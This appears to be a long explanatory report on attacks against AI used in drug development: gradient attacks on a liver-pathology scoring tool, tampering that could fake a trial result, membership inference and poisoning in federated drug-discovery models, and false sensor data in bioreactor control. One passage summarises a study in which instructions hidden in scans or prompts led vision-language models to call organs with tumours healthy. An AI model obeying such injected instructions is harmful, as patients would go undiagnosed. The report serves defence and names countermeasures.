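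EMA's committee adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025. The FDA qualified the tool on 8 December 2025, more than five years after PathAI submitted its letter of intent in April 2020. Both agencies accept it for enrolling patients and for measuring primary or secondary endpoints in phase 2 and phase 3 trials. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the FDA's decision covers endpoints for accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on early evidence that it is likely to help. EMA's opinion does not cover the final endpoint of progression to cirrhosis. The FDA holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation.

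The tool is now called AIM-MASH AI Assist, after the disease itself was renamed (PathAI, 2025). In January, the medical news site AJMC (2026) mentioned it in connection with plans for pemvidutide, another MASH drug. Roche agreed on 7 May to buy PathAI (Roche, 2026), and the deal was expected to close in the second half of the year (Davis Polk, *Roche acquisition of PathAI*).

### How a tiny change can fool a model

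The best-known way to carry out an evasion attack is the *fast gradient sign method*, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015. The attacker calculates

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

where *x* is the original image as a list of pixel values and *L* is the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. The gradient ∇*L* gives, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, as +1 or −1, and ε is the size of the change. Every pixel therefore moves by the same small amount in whichever direction makes the answer worse. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker calculates the loss for that answer and subtracts the term instead of adding it.

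A simple linear model shows why this works. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Every change now pushes the score upwards, and the total shift is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

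although no input has moved by more than 0.01. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, it would typically shift the score by only about 0.03, which is why a model can cope well with a slightly noisy scanner and still fail against an attacker.

Neural networks behave almost linearly over very small changes to their input, and a digital slide has far more than 1,000 pixels. A stronger method, *projected gradient descent*, takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.

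AIM-NASH would be harder to fool than the linear model. The attacker would have to change the labels of many pixels in a way that also made the graph networks produce the desired score. Pathologists can display those labels as a coloured overlay on the slide, and they might notice scar tissue marked in a healthy area. But they may not pay much attention to the overlay, since pathologists in the validation study rated its usefulness as neutral 40% to 50% of the time.

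### Experiments on medical images

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh et al., 2022) describes the experiments closest to an attack on AIM-NASH. The researchers attacked models that classify tumours from pathology slides. Convolutional networks, the type AIM-NASH uses to label pixels, were highly vulnerable, whether or not the attacker knew the model's internal workings. Vision transformers, a newer design, were just as accurate on unaltered slides and far harder to fool.

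In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2024) used prompt injection instead. They tested four vision-language models, which take both images and text, on scans of nine patients with clearly visible liver tumours. They added an instruction, such as one to say the organ looked healthy, to the text prompt, the scan itself or an image shown just before it. A physician then judged whether each answer missed the tumour.

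| Model | Tumour missed, no attack | Tumour missed, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 26% | 61% |

Tiny or almost invisible text worked about as well as large, clear text. Even without an attack, the four models missed so many tumours that no trial should have relied on them. All four date from 2024 or earlier. The journal version of the study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, raised the number of attacks from 297 to 594 and again found every model susceptible. In the later experiment, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues hid text in hospital letters, so it does not show how newer models handle text hidden in scans.

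AIM-NASH has no language model, so its networks would process a sentence hidden in an image as a patch of dark pixels, not as an instruction. Hidden sentences are a danger to trials that instead use a general-purpose model to read scans.

### What access each attack needs

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Does rescanning or compression help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack using the real model | Weights, code and permission to change image files | Both can weaken it |
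| Gradient attack using an imitation | Many answers from the real model, and permission to change files | Both can weaken it, and it may not work on the real model |
| Hidden text | A way to add text to the image | Rescanning removes text added to the file, but light compression may leave it readable |
| Swapped or relabelled images | Permission to change files or labels | Compression does nothing, but rescanning can reveal a swap |

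A gradient attack would probably have to happen after the slide is scanned, because differences in staining, focus and lighting would obscure such small changes on the glass. AIM-NASH has a bulk upload that sends images and patient labels straight to cloud storage, so anyone who can write to that storage could tamper with them before a pathologist sees them. *JPEG compression*, which shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, removes part of a small change, but an attacker who knows the compression settings can allow for them when calculating the change.

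Swapping images requires no knowledge of machine learning. If someone exchanged the labels on a patient's first and last biopsies, a worsening liver would appear to improve, even though the tool and the pathologist scored each image correctly.

### What wrong scores do to a trial's result

Suppose the endpoint is whether each patient responded. *Sensitivity* (*Se*) is the share of true responders that the scoring identifies as responders, and *specificity* (*Sp*) is the share of true non-responders that it identifies as non-responders. If a fraction *p* of a group truly responded, the measured response rate is

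Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

The term (1 − *Sp*) is the same for the drug and placebo groups if the errors have nothing to do with treatment. It disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

measured difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the trial measures 80% of the true difference. If 40% of patients on the drug and 20% on placebo truly responded, the measured rates would be 42% and 26%, a difference of 16 percentage points instead of 20. The trial would need about 1.7 times as many patients to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

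Errors that depend on treatment are more dangerous because they can create an effect that does not exist. Suppose a useless drug is tested in 600 patients, half of them on placebo, and 20% of each group respond. An AI model with 90% sensitivity and specificity would score 26% of each group as responders. An attacker then alters the images of 24 non-responders in the drug group, 4% of all patients in the trial, so that the model scores them as responders. The drug group's measured response rate rises to 34%, and a standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, below the usual limit of 0.05.

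### Blinding and randomisation as security controls

The randomisation and blinding that trials use to prevent bias also make this attack harder. With randomisation, nothing about patients at the start of the trial predicts which treatment they will get, and blinding keeps the treatment list from anyone who handles the images. An attacker without the list who altered 24 non-responders' images would on average pick 12 from each group. The chance that all 24 would belong to the drug group is about one in 30 million.

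An attacker can sabotage a good drug without the list, but it takes more work. Even if the scoring were otherwise perfect, the attacker would have to make about 60 of the 600 results wrong to shrink a difference of 20 percentage points to 16.

Blinding fails if the attacker steals the treatment list, so a sponsor should keep that list and the images in systems with different administrators and passwords. Blinding can also fail without a theft if the drug causes marked weight loss or distinctive side effects, because an attacker with access to the trial database could use them to make a good guess at who is taking it.

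Biopsy images may reveal which patients received the drug. If a drug clears fat from the liver, malicious software could improve the fibrosis score only on follow-up biopsies with little fat. Most of those would come from treated patients, so the errors would favour the drug even if neither the attacker nor the software had access to the list of treatment assignments. A model could make the same mistake without an attacker if it tended to underestimate scarring in tissue that had lost its fat.

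Some trials have no such protection. In an open-label trial, everyone knows who is getting the drug. In a trial with no comparison group, any error that adds responders makes the drug look better.

### Protecting the images and the model

A sponsor can have the scanner's computer calculate a cryptographic hash of each image as soon as it creates the file, then check the hash just before the model reads the image. The hash should also cover the patient code and the biopsy date, or swapped labels would go unnoticed. PathAI's platform displays slides in a different file format, and converting a file changes its hash, so the software has to check the original first and then hash the converted copy. Hashing cannot help if a technician scans the wrong slide or an intruder controls the scanner's computer.

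The laboratory can also check for tampering by rescanning the glass slides. With AIM-NASH, about 7% of fibrosis stages change on a rescan even when no image has been altered, which would be about 44 of 600 biopsies. The 24 altered images in the example would therefore be hard to pick out individually, but their scores would all move in the same direction, whereas ordinary changes should go both ways.

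Both regulators reviewed a particular version of AIM-NASH, and EMA's qualification is valid only while the model stays locked. This makes tampering with the model easier to detect. The tool gives identical scores on identical images, so a sponsor can keep a set of reference images and run them regularly. Any changed score means something in the system has changed, though the test would probably miss a backdoor.

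Because a locked model does not change, an attacker can practise on it for years. PathAI lists security changes among the major changes that require new validation.

*Adversarial training* makes the model itself harder to fool. Developers generate attacked images during training and teach the model to score them correctly. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that this reduced the success of evasion attacks on a skin-image model by 58%, but accuracy on normal images fell by 12% and training took 1.8 times as long. Combining it with JPEG compression and noise filters blocked 72% of attacked images and reduced accuracy by only 3%. These figures are weak evidence because the paper describes a poisoning experiment in detail but does not explain how the evasion tests were run. Even a much smaller loss of accuracy would matter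 in a trial, because it would shrink the measured effect in every patient group whether or not an attack occurred. The retrained model might also need to be qualified again.

A second pathologist can check a random sample of slides, but the check is reliable only if they can't see the tool's scores. When pairs of pathologists used AIM-NASH on the same slides, their agreement on fibrosis (weighted kappa) was between 0.906 and 1, compared with 0.091 to 0.735 without the tool. Two pathologists who see an altered score may therefore both accept it.

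Independent readers, by contrast, often disagree for innocent reasons. In one of PathAI's studies, pairs of pathologists working alone gave the same fibrosis stage only 61.5% of the time. If 24 of the 600 biopsy images in the example were altered, a sample of 60 would contain two or three of them, along with about 23 ordinary disagreements. A small sample can catch widespread tampering, but detecting only 24 altered images would probably require a second reading of every follow-up biopsy. A statistician who has the treatment list and no other role in the trial could then check whether the tool's scores were more favourable than the second reader's in the drug group but not in the placebo group.

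## What a shared drug-discovery model reveals about its training data

Drug companies sometimes let outsiders use a model or help train it, because a model trained on several companies' data may predict better than one trained on a single company's data. Those outsiders may then be able to study the model and work out which molecules or patients were in its training data, without breaking into any systems. The evidence for this comes from experiments, not from known incidents.

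### Ten rivals and one model

The best-known project of this kind is MELLODDY, in which ten drug companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, used federated learning to train models over three years. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. The models predicted how a molecule would behave in laboratory tests, or *assays*, such as whether it would block a certain protein. Each company kept its compounds, most of which had no patent yet, and its choice of assays secret from the others.

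Each model therefore had two parts, a *trunk* that all ten companies trained together and a *head* that each company kept from the others. The trunk's input was a *fingerprint*, a list of ones and zeros that records which small structural patterns a molecule contains. The trunk turned the fingerprint into general chemical features, and the head turned those features into predictions for the company's own assays.

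*MELLODDY* (2022), the paper on the project's results, reports a dataset of more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules in more than 40,000 assays. Most were auxiliary data, largely from quick screens at a single concentration. Only about 100 million belonged to the main prediction tasks.

All ten companies got slightly better models. Oldenhof and colleagues report typical gains of 4% in sorting molecules into active and inactive, 2% in estimating how active they are, and 10% in the range of molecules for which the model can predict with confidence. The first two figures are percentages of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the companies' own models scored 0.6 to 0.8 on sorting, where 1 is perfect, so the typical gain would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71.

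Each company kept its data in its own Amazon cloud account and cut that account off from the internet before uploading anything. An outside firm, Cirosec, audited the platform. The companies' security experts then reviewed the findings and the code, and all the partners signed off. After that, at least three companies had to review every change to the code. This kind of audit can show that the data stay where they should, but not how much the trained model reveals about them.

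### One round of training

The table follows a single round of training in MELLODDY.

| Step | The company sees | The central server sees | The other nine companies see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company runs a batch of its molecules through the trunk and its head, and calculates how each weight should change | Its own data and changes | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2. It applies the changes to its head | Its new head | Nothing | Nothing |
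| 3. It adds secret numbers, called masks, to the changes for the trunk and sends the result | Its own changes and masks | Numbers that look random | Nothing |
| 4. The server adds up all ten messages and returns the total | The masked total | The masked total | The masked total |
| 5. Every company removes the last mask and updates its copy of the trunk | The combined change and the new trunk | Nothing | The combined change and the new trunk |

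The masking in steps 3 to 5 is called *secure aggregation*. Take three companies, A, B and C, whose changes to one weight are 3, 5 and −2. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for A and B, 22 for B and C, and 15 for C and A, the companies get

A: 3 + 40 − 15 = 28

B: 5 − 40 + 22 = −13

C: −2 − 22 + 15 = −9

These add up to 6, the same as the original changes, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. In MELLODDY, every company also added the same mask, which the server did not know. If that mask is 100, the server receives 128, 87 and 91 and returns 306, and each company subtracts 300 to get 6. The real system did this for many weights at once, with random masks.

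### What an update can leak

Without masks, the server could learn a good deal. In the first layer of the network, the change to the weight that connects structural pattern *j* to unit *i* is proportional to

δᵢ × xⱼ

where *xⱼ* is 1 if the molecule contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't, and δᵢ measures how the error depends on that unit. Weights for patterns that the molecule lacks do not change at all, so an update from one molecule would reveal most or all of its fingerprint. A batch of many molecules blurs the picture but does not erase it. Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, adapted several known attacks to this setting. According to Oldenhof and colleagues, membership inference on a single company's update was more than 90% accurate.

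Secure aggregation hides that update from the attacker, but every company still sees the sum of the updates and the model's shared trunk. A curious partner can test whether a compound was in the combined training data. If it was, the partner learns that one of the other nine companies has used it, but not which one.

That protection weakens when the membership changes. If a compound's traces disappear from the total in the round after a company leaves, the compound was probably that company's. MELLODDY addressed this with a legal rule that companies may join or leave only in groups. The protection is also weaker with fewer partners. With only two, each could subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's exactly, while with five, four would have to collude to recover the fifth's.

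### One dishonest partner

A partner can also send a harmful update. If the server averages ten updates, a partner can move the trunk by a chosen amount by sending a change ten times as large. MELLODDY's audited software would have made that difficult, but a partner could still have fed it false data while it was working correctly.

The project's risk analysis excluded poisoning. It assumed that partners would follow the rules while trying to learn what they could, because a company that corrupts its own training data may hurt its own model more than anyone else's. This assumption is reasonable for a competitor that wants a good model, but it does not cover an intruder who has taken over one partner's account and has no use for the model, or a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. The private heads do limit the damage, because an attacker who cannot see the other companies' heads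 or assays could more easily degrade the trunk than plant a chosen error in a rival's predictions.

The usual defence is to compare the partners' updates and discard any that stand out, but secure aggregation hides individual updates from both whoever would compare them and auditors. An investigator who finds that the trunk is faulty therefore cannot tell who caused it. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would take more than a year in their hypothetical case of a poisoned pathology model. Secure aggregation also makes it harder to measure how much each partner's data helped, which matters if the partners want to share revenue from the model.

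Each company can at least test every new trunk on data it has held back and return to an earlier version if scores fall. Partners could also keep their unmasked updates and give an auditor a cryptographic hash of each one. After an incident, the auditor could demand the updates and use the hashes to check that nobody had changed them. However, the stored updates would be a target for theft.

### A newer project with larger gains

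The AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, a group of nine drug companies, applies federated learning to a different problem, predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein with a drug molecule attached, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Berlin-based Apheris runs the platform. Public data for this task are scarce. The main public archive has more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,000 include a drug-like molecule, according to *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 网易.

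Five of the companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) fine-tuned the open model OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 private structures in under ten weeks. NetEase reported the results in September 2026. On more than 1,000 structures the companies had held back, the share of cases in which the model positioned the drug molecule correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. Boltz-2, the best public model in the comparison, reached about 36.5%. A control model trained on newer public data but no private structures did clearly worse than the federated model, so the private data seem to explain the gain. The team has not yet tested the model on public benchmarks or against the newest systems.

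Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which opened in September 2025, gives small biotechnology companies free use of 18 models that Lilly trained on its own data. In return, the companies let Lilly train the models on their data. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* quotes TuneLab's head, Aliza Apple, as saying that improving the models is "the entire premise of the project".

The AISB team attacked its own model with membership inference and attempts to reconstruct the training data, and found no leak that an attacker could use. The team also argued that an attacker would need a compound's complete experimental structure to test whether the model was trained on it, and so would learn almost nothing new. This argument is weaker if two companies are working on the same compound, since one could already have the structure and still want to know whether the other has it too. The failed attacks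 also don't prove that the model is safe. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that a standard form of membership inference has underestimated how much models leak.

### Testing for a molecule

Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, attacked models that each predict one property of a molecule. The attacker sees only the model's numerical answers, as a customer of a web service might. One of the team's two methods, the *likelihood ratio attack*, works like this:

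1. The attacker collects molecules similar to those in the training data and trains several imitations, called *shadow models*. Some of them see the molecule in question during training and some do not.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes *p*, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for that molecule, and converts it to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
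3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models that saw the molecule and another to the values from models that did not.
4. The attacker puts the molecule to the real model and calculates how much more likely its answer is under the first curve than under the second. If the ratio is high enough, the attacker flags the molecule as a training example.

The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times for each of four datasets and six ways of representing a molecule. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of training molecules that the attack flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of other molecules it wrongly flags. The last column shows the results when they set the threshold high enough to produce no false positives in the test.

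| Property | Training molecules | Result with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to enter the brain | 859 | 9 to 26 molecules found with most representations (2 expected by chance) |
| Tendency to cause mutations | 3,264 | Better than chance |
| Binding to an enzyme | 48,837 | Only one of the two attacks beat chance |
| Blocking a heart channel, a sign of toxicity | 137,853 | Only one of the two attacks beat chance |

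Smaller datasets leaked more. In one typical run on the smallest dataset, the likelihood ratio attack found 23 of the 859 molecules, and adding the second method raised the total to 53. This happened even though the team had used several standard techniques to discourage the models from memorising their examples.

Leakage also depended on how molecules were represented. Models using *graphs*, which describe a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, leaked less than those using a text format or any of three kinds of fingerprint. With graphs, the attacks' median true-positive rate was about 66% lower, and on the two large datasets neither attack beat chance at the strictest threshold. The graph models were also among the most accurate. MELLODDY used a type of fingerprint that leaked more than graphs in these tests.

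Molecules from the rarer class were easier to find, up to 20 times easier in some settings. In the enzyme dataset, that class is the few molecules that bind, the ones a drug company most wants to keep secret. Molecules with unusual structures were also easier to find in most cases.

Krüger and colleagues tested only models that make yes-or-no predictions, not ones that estimate a quantity. Their attacker also had plenty of similar molecules with known properties. A rival drug company might well have those, and earlier research suggests that an attacker without them could use artificial examples generated from the target model.

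### What a flag is worth to a competitor

A low false-positive rate matters because most of the molecules that a competitor might test were never in the training data. Suppose a competitor has a list of 1,000,000 candidates, of which 10,000 were used in training, and the attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags

10,000 × 0.05 = 500 training molecules

990,000 × 0.001 = 990 other molecules

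so 500 of its 1,490 flags, or about 34%, are right. A random pick from the list would be right 1% of the time.

A 5% true-positive rate is optimistic for the attacker but not absurd, since the two methods together found 6% of the smallest dataset. The false-positive rate is harder to estimate because the test on that dataset included only 859 molecules from outside the training data. With so few molecules, a result of zero false positives is compatible with an actual rate of up to about 0.35%. At that rate, the competitor would get nearly 3,500 false flags instead of 990.

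The competitor could look for clusters of similar molecules among the 1,490 flags, which might show what a rival is working on. But the attack misses 9,500 of the 10,000 training molecules, and the competitor in this example starts with an unusually good list. There are so many possible drug-like molecules that a rival's secret compounds would be much rarer in any computer-generated list. If only 100 of the million were in the training data, the attack would flag five of them along with about 1,000 others.

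The attack is more promising for checking a single compound. Suppose a competitor is already developing a compound and thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has tested it too. The attack flags 5% of training molecules and 0.1% of others, so a flag raises the odds 50-fold, from 1:4 to 50:4, which is a probability of about 93%. This could affect when the competitor files a patent or whether it continues development. However, the attack usually raises no flag even if the rival has tested the compound, and the estimate then falls only to 19%.

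Membership inference therefore works fairly well for confirming a suspicion that a particular compound was in the training data, but it is a poor way to discover a rival's secrets in bulk. In a project like MELLODDY, a competitor who confirmed such a suspicion would still not know which partner had the compound.

### Copying a model through its answers

A customer who copies a model through model extraction avoids the cost of the laboratory work behind the original.

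A very simple model shows how much exact answers reveal. Suppose a model gives each position in a 2,048-bit fingerprint a weight, adds up the weights for the patterns present together with a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*. Then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₄₈*x*₂₀₄₈ + *b*

and every query gives the attacker one equation with 2,049 unknowns. After 2,049 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for all of them. A neural network has no such neat solution, so the attacker needs many more queries and gets an approximation, which may be good for molecules like those in the queries and poor elsewhere.

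MELLODDY's partners already had the shared trunk, and no outsider could query their private heads. A company that sells predictions over the internet is more exposed because it has to let customers query its model.

### Trial participants

The same attacks apply to models trained on patient data, and learning that someone joined a rare disease trial can reveal their diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) accepts that sensitive datasets carry this risk but doubts that the attacks disclose much in most other cases. A training set usually contains only some of the people it could have included, so anyone the attack flags can plausibly deny having taken part. If the set includes all of them, their membership is already known.

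With the attack from the worked example, the risk depends heavily on what share of eligible patients joined the trial. If 300 of 300,000 people with a common disease took part, a flag raises the probability that the patient was in the trial from 0.1% to about 5%. If 300 of 3,000 took part, it rises from 10% to about 85%. Trials in rare diseases are more worrying than large trials in common ones. The attacker also needs most of the patient's record before running the attack, so the most likely attacker is someone who already has medical data, such as an insurer or a thief with records from another breach.

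*Synthetic data*, records of invented patients generated by a model trained on real ones, may still reproduce details of real patients, though sponsors sometimes share it in the hope of avoiding the problem. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), language models and image generators can reproduce training examples when someone samples from them repeatedly. Patients with unusual combinations of age, diagnosis and test results are probably most at risk, because models tend to memorise outliers. Before releasing synthetic records, a sponsor can measure how close each one is to the nearest real patient in the training data and to the nearest real patient outside it. If the records are consistently closer to the training patients, the generator is copying from its training data.

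Even so, *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses that releasing a model is fundamentally different from releasing its training data, because an attacker must attack the model to infer anything about the data. The intruders who copied coded trial records from Novo Nordisk, by contrast, obtained the data directly.

### A mathematical limit on leakage

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. In the usual method, the developer caps the influence of each record on every update and then adds random noise. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible models,

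P(the model from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(the model from *D*′ is in *S*) + δ

A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To apply this to membership inference, let *S* be all the models for which the attacker would say that the record was in the training data. If *D* contains the record, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate. If *D*′ does not, the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. Therefore

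TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. The table shows the result for the million candidates, assuming a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Most training molecules flagged | Highest share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 27 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 74 | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 546 | 36% |
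| 8 | No limit | 10,000 | 91% |

The attack in the worked example is thus impossible if ε is below about 3.9. An ε of 8 gives no useful guarantee against it, but the model may still leak little, because the formula gives the worst case and real attacks may do much less.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. Drug chemists make compounds in families, so an ε of 1 for a single molecule becomes 10 for a family of ten, which is no protection by this measure. Similarly, a model trained on ten visits per patient needs a guarantee that covers all of a patient's visits together.

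The main drawback of differential privacy is lost accuracy. Oldenhof and colleagues rejected it for MELLODDY because the loss was unacceptable. The project's gains were so small that a little noise could have wiped them out. Differential privacy's cap on each example's influence also affects rare molecules most, because the model has few similar examples to reinforce what it learns from them. By contrast, the US Department of Energy's *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (MIA)* (2026) describes a framework that uses differential privacy to reduce leakage from federated updates while keeping the model useful. The same project uses AI agents to devise new membership inference attacks, so a model that resists current attacks may still be vulnerable to future ones.

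### Query limits and coarser answers

Simpler measures make particular attacks harder but don't guarantee protection. A limit of 1,000 molecules a day would make a search through a million candidates take nearly three years, and it would slow model extraction just as much, unless the attacker opened several accounts. It would not stop a competitor from checking whether one particular compound was in the training data, because the competitor can train the shadow models elsewhere and send a single query.

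Coarser answers help more against that competitor. Probabilities of 0.990 and 0.999 look nearly the same to a chemist, but step 2 of the likelihood ratio attack turns them into 4.6 and 6.9, a gap that could be the difference between the two curves. A service that reports only "high", "medium" or "low" removes most of this information. It also slows extraction, because the attacker learns less from each answer. However, chemists can no longer rank the molecules within a group.

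A company can also choose a graph model if it predicts equally well, and leave its most secret compounds out of the training data. Krüger and colleagues have published software that runs their attacks on a company's own data, so the company can measure the leak before it gives anyone access to the model. The test should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, separately for the rare class, because a low average over all molecules can hide leaks of the few valuable ones.

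## AI that monitors and controls drug manufacturing

Drug makers use AI to estimate quantities that they cannot measure continuously, to detect faults and sometimes to adjust equipment. Unlike a wrong score in a trial, which distorts the evidence about a medicine, a wrong reading in a factory can change the medicine itself. Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack on such a model in a drug plant. The experiments described below used simulations, recorded data and small laboratory rigs.

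### Soft sensors and controllers

Many biological medicines, such as antibodies, come from living cells that grow in a tank called a *bioreactor*. The cells consume glucose, so a pump has to keep adding more. A laboratory can accurately measure the glucose in a sample, but staff might take only one sample a day.

A *soft sensor* fills the gap with a model that estimates one quantity from others that are easier to measure. For glucose, the input may come from *Raman spectroscopy*, in which an instrument shines a laser into the culture and records how the molecules scatter the light. Developers train the model on light readings paired with laboratory results, and it then produces a new estimate every few minutes. Frequent laboratory tests are slow, expensive and somewhat variable, according to *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025). Some quantities have no reliable real-time instrument. *A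 Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (2025) therefore estimates the concentration of penicillin in a fermenter from 22 other variables.

Both studies used IndPenSim, a simulation based on records from a real 100,000-litre penicillin fermenter. Anyone can download 100 simulated batches. A controller using Raman readings runs 30 of them, and another ten contain faults, according to *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (2025). These are ordinary process faults, not attacks.

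The *controller* compares the soft sensor's estimate with a target, the *setpoint*, and adjusts the pump. A common rule is

feed rate = *u*₀ + *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t*

where *u*₀ is the normal feed rate and *e* is the setpoint minus the reading. The second term responds to the present error. The third, *integral control*, adds up past errors and keeps changing the feed rate until the error is zero. This is useful when the cells multiply and need more glucose than expected. But the controller has no access to the glucose itself, so what it brings to the setpoint is the reading. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) gives this dependence on real-time data as the reason why chemical processes are sensitive to false data.

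### A false half gram of glucose

Suppose the setpoint is 2.0 g/L, and an attacker has access to the computer that passes the soft sensor's estimates to the controller. The attacker adds 0.5 g/L to every estimate. Once the controller has settled,

true glucose + 0.5 = 2.0

so the true level is 1.5 g/L, while the operator's display shows 2.0. The table follows the change hour by hour, assuming that the cells consume 0.25 g/L an hour, *K*ₚ is 0.4 and *K*ᵢ is 0.04.

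| Hours after the attack begins | Display (g/L) | True glucose (g/L) | Feed rate (g/L per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.70 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 1.99 | 1.49 | 0.25 |

An operator would probably notice the jump to 2.5 g/L. An attacker could instead raise the false amount by 0.01 g/L an hour for 50 hours. The controller would correct each small rise, and the displayed value would stay within about 0.02 g/L of the setpoint.

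The pump's records would also look normal. The feed rate returns to 0.25 because the cells still consume glucose as fast as before. Over ten days, the pump delivers about 60 g/L, only 0.5 g/L less than it should. That shortfall is less than 1%, which could easily be within the pump's own error.

The harm depends on the process, and many cultures would tolerate 1.5 g/L. If the attacker added 1.9 g/L to the reading instead of 0.5, the cells would have only 0.1 g/L and would probably starve. Subtracting from the reading would give the cells too much glucose, which can make them produce more lactic acid and lets more sugar attach to the product.

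### Which quality tests would notice

| Test | Would it catch the 0.5 g/L fault? |
|---|---|
| Daily glucose sample on a separate analyser | Yes, if someone compares it with the soft sensor over several days |
| Amount of antibody produced | Only if the yield falls by more than it usually varies |
| Sugar chains attached to the antibody | Perhaps, because a shortage of glucose can change them |
| Potency | Only if the antibody has changed enough to work differently |
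| Identity, sterility and bacterial toxins | No |

Only the first test measures glucose. The others measure its effects, and the company accepts any result within a range. A batch's results could therefore move from the middle of the range to its edge and still pass. If the attack continued over many batches, a chart of the results might reveal the shift, but staff would have innocent explanations to consider first, such as a new lot of nutrients or an ageing cell line.

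In factories with several linked stages, false data at one stage may have no physical effect there and cause trouble only later in the process (*GLHAD*, 2023). In an antibody plant, for example, the culture might look healthy and the purification staff might be the first to notice something odd. They would start by checking their own equipment.

### Experiments with false readings

*No Need to Know Physics* (2020) describes how an attacker could disturb a process while hiding the disturbance. The attacker first reads the plant's data to learn what normal operation looks like, then sends harmful commands to the equipment and false sensor readings to the monitoring system. Each false reading takes effort, so the attacker wants to falsify as few as possible.

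*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) counted how many that would be for a series of attacks on a water-treatment process. The table shows some results for a detector that used only continuous measurements, such as tank levels and flows.

| Attack | Measurements that revealed it | Measurements altered to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one level reading so that a tank runs too low | 4 | 1 |
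| Disrupt ultraviolet treatment and filtration | 10 | 2 |
| Stop a pump and falsify a flow reading to reduce output | 12 | 5 |
| Overflow one tank and stop the flow into another | 12 | 10 |
| Lower one level reading so that a tank overflows | 5 | The method failed |

The first attack resembles the one on the bioreactor, and altering a single measurement was enough to hide it. The last attack is nearly the reverse of the first, but the method could not hide it from this detector. A sponsor cannot assume that a monitoring system is harder to deceive because the plant has more sensors.

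*Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) used data from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant. The researchers inserted each attack into normal data at 20 different times and adjusted it to avoid sudden jumps. In some scenarios, the plant's historian, the database that stores past readings, did not contain the abnormal value. A detector that reads only the historian has little evidence of these attacks, which is a reason to examine network messages as well.

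How well an attack hides can also be measured mathematically. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* defines an attack as ε-stealthy if no detector can keep catching it with a set probability while its false-alarm probability shrinks exponentially faster than the rate ε. Roughly, after *n* readings the false-alarm probability is at least e^(−ε*n*). If ε is 0.01, a detector needs about 1,400 readings to reduce that probability to one in a million, which takes nearly a day at one reading a minute. A smaller ε makes it take longer.

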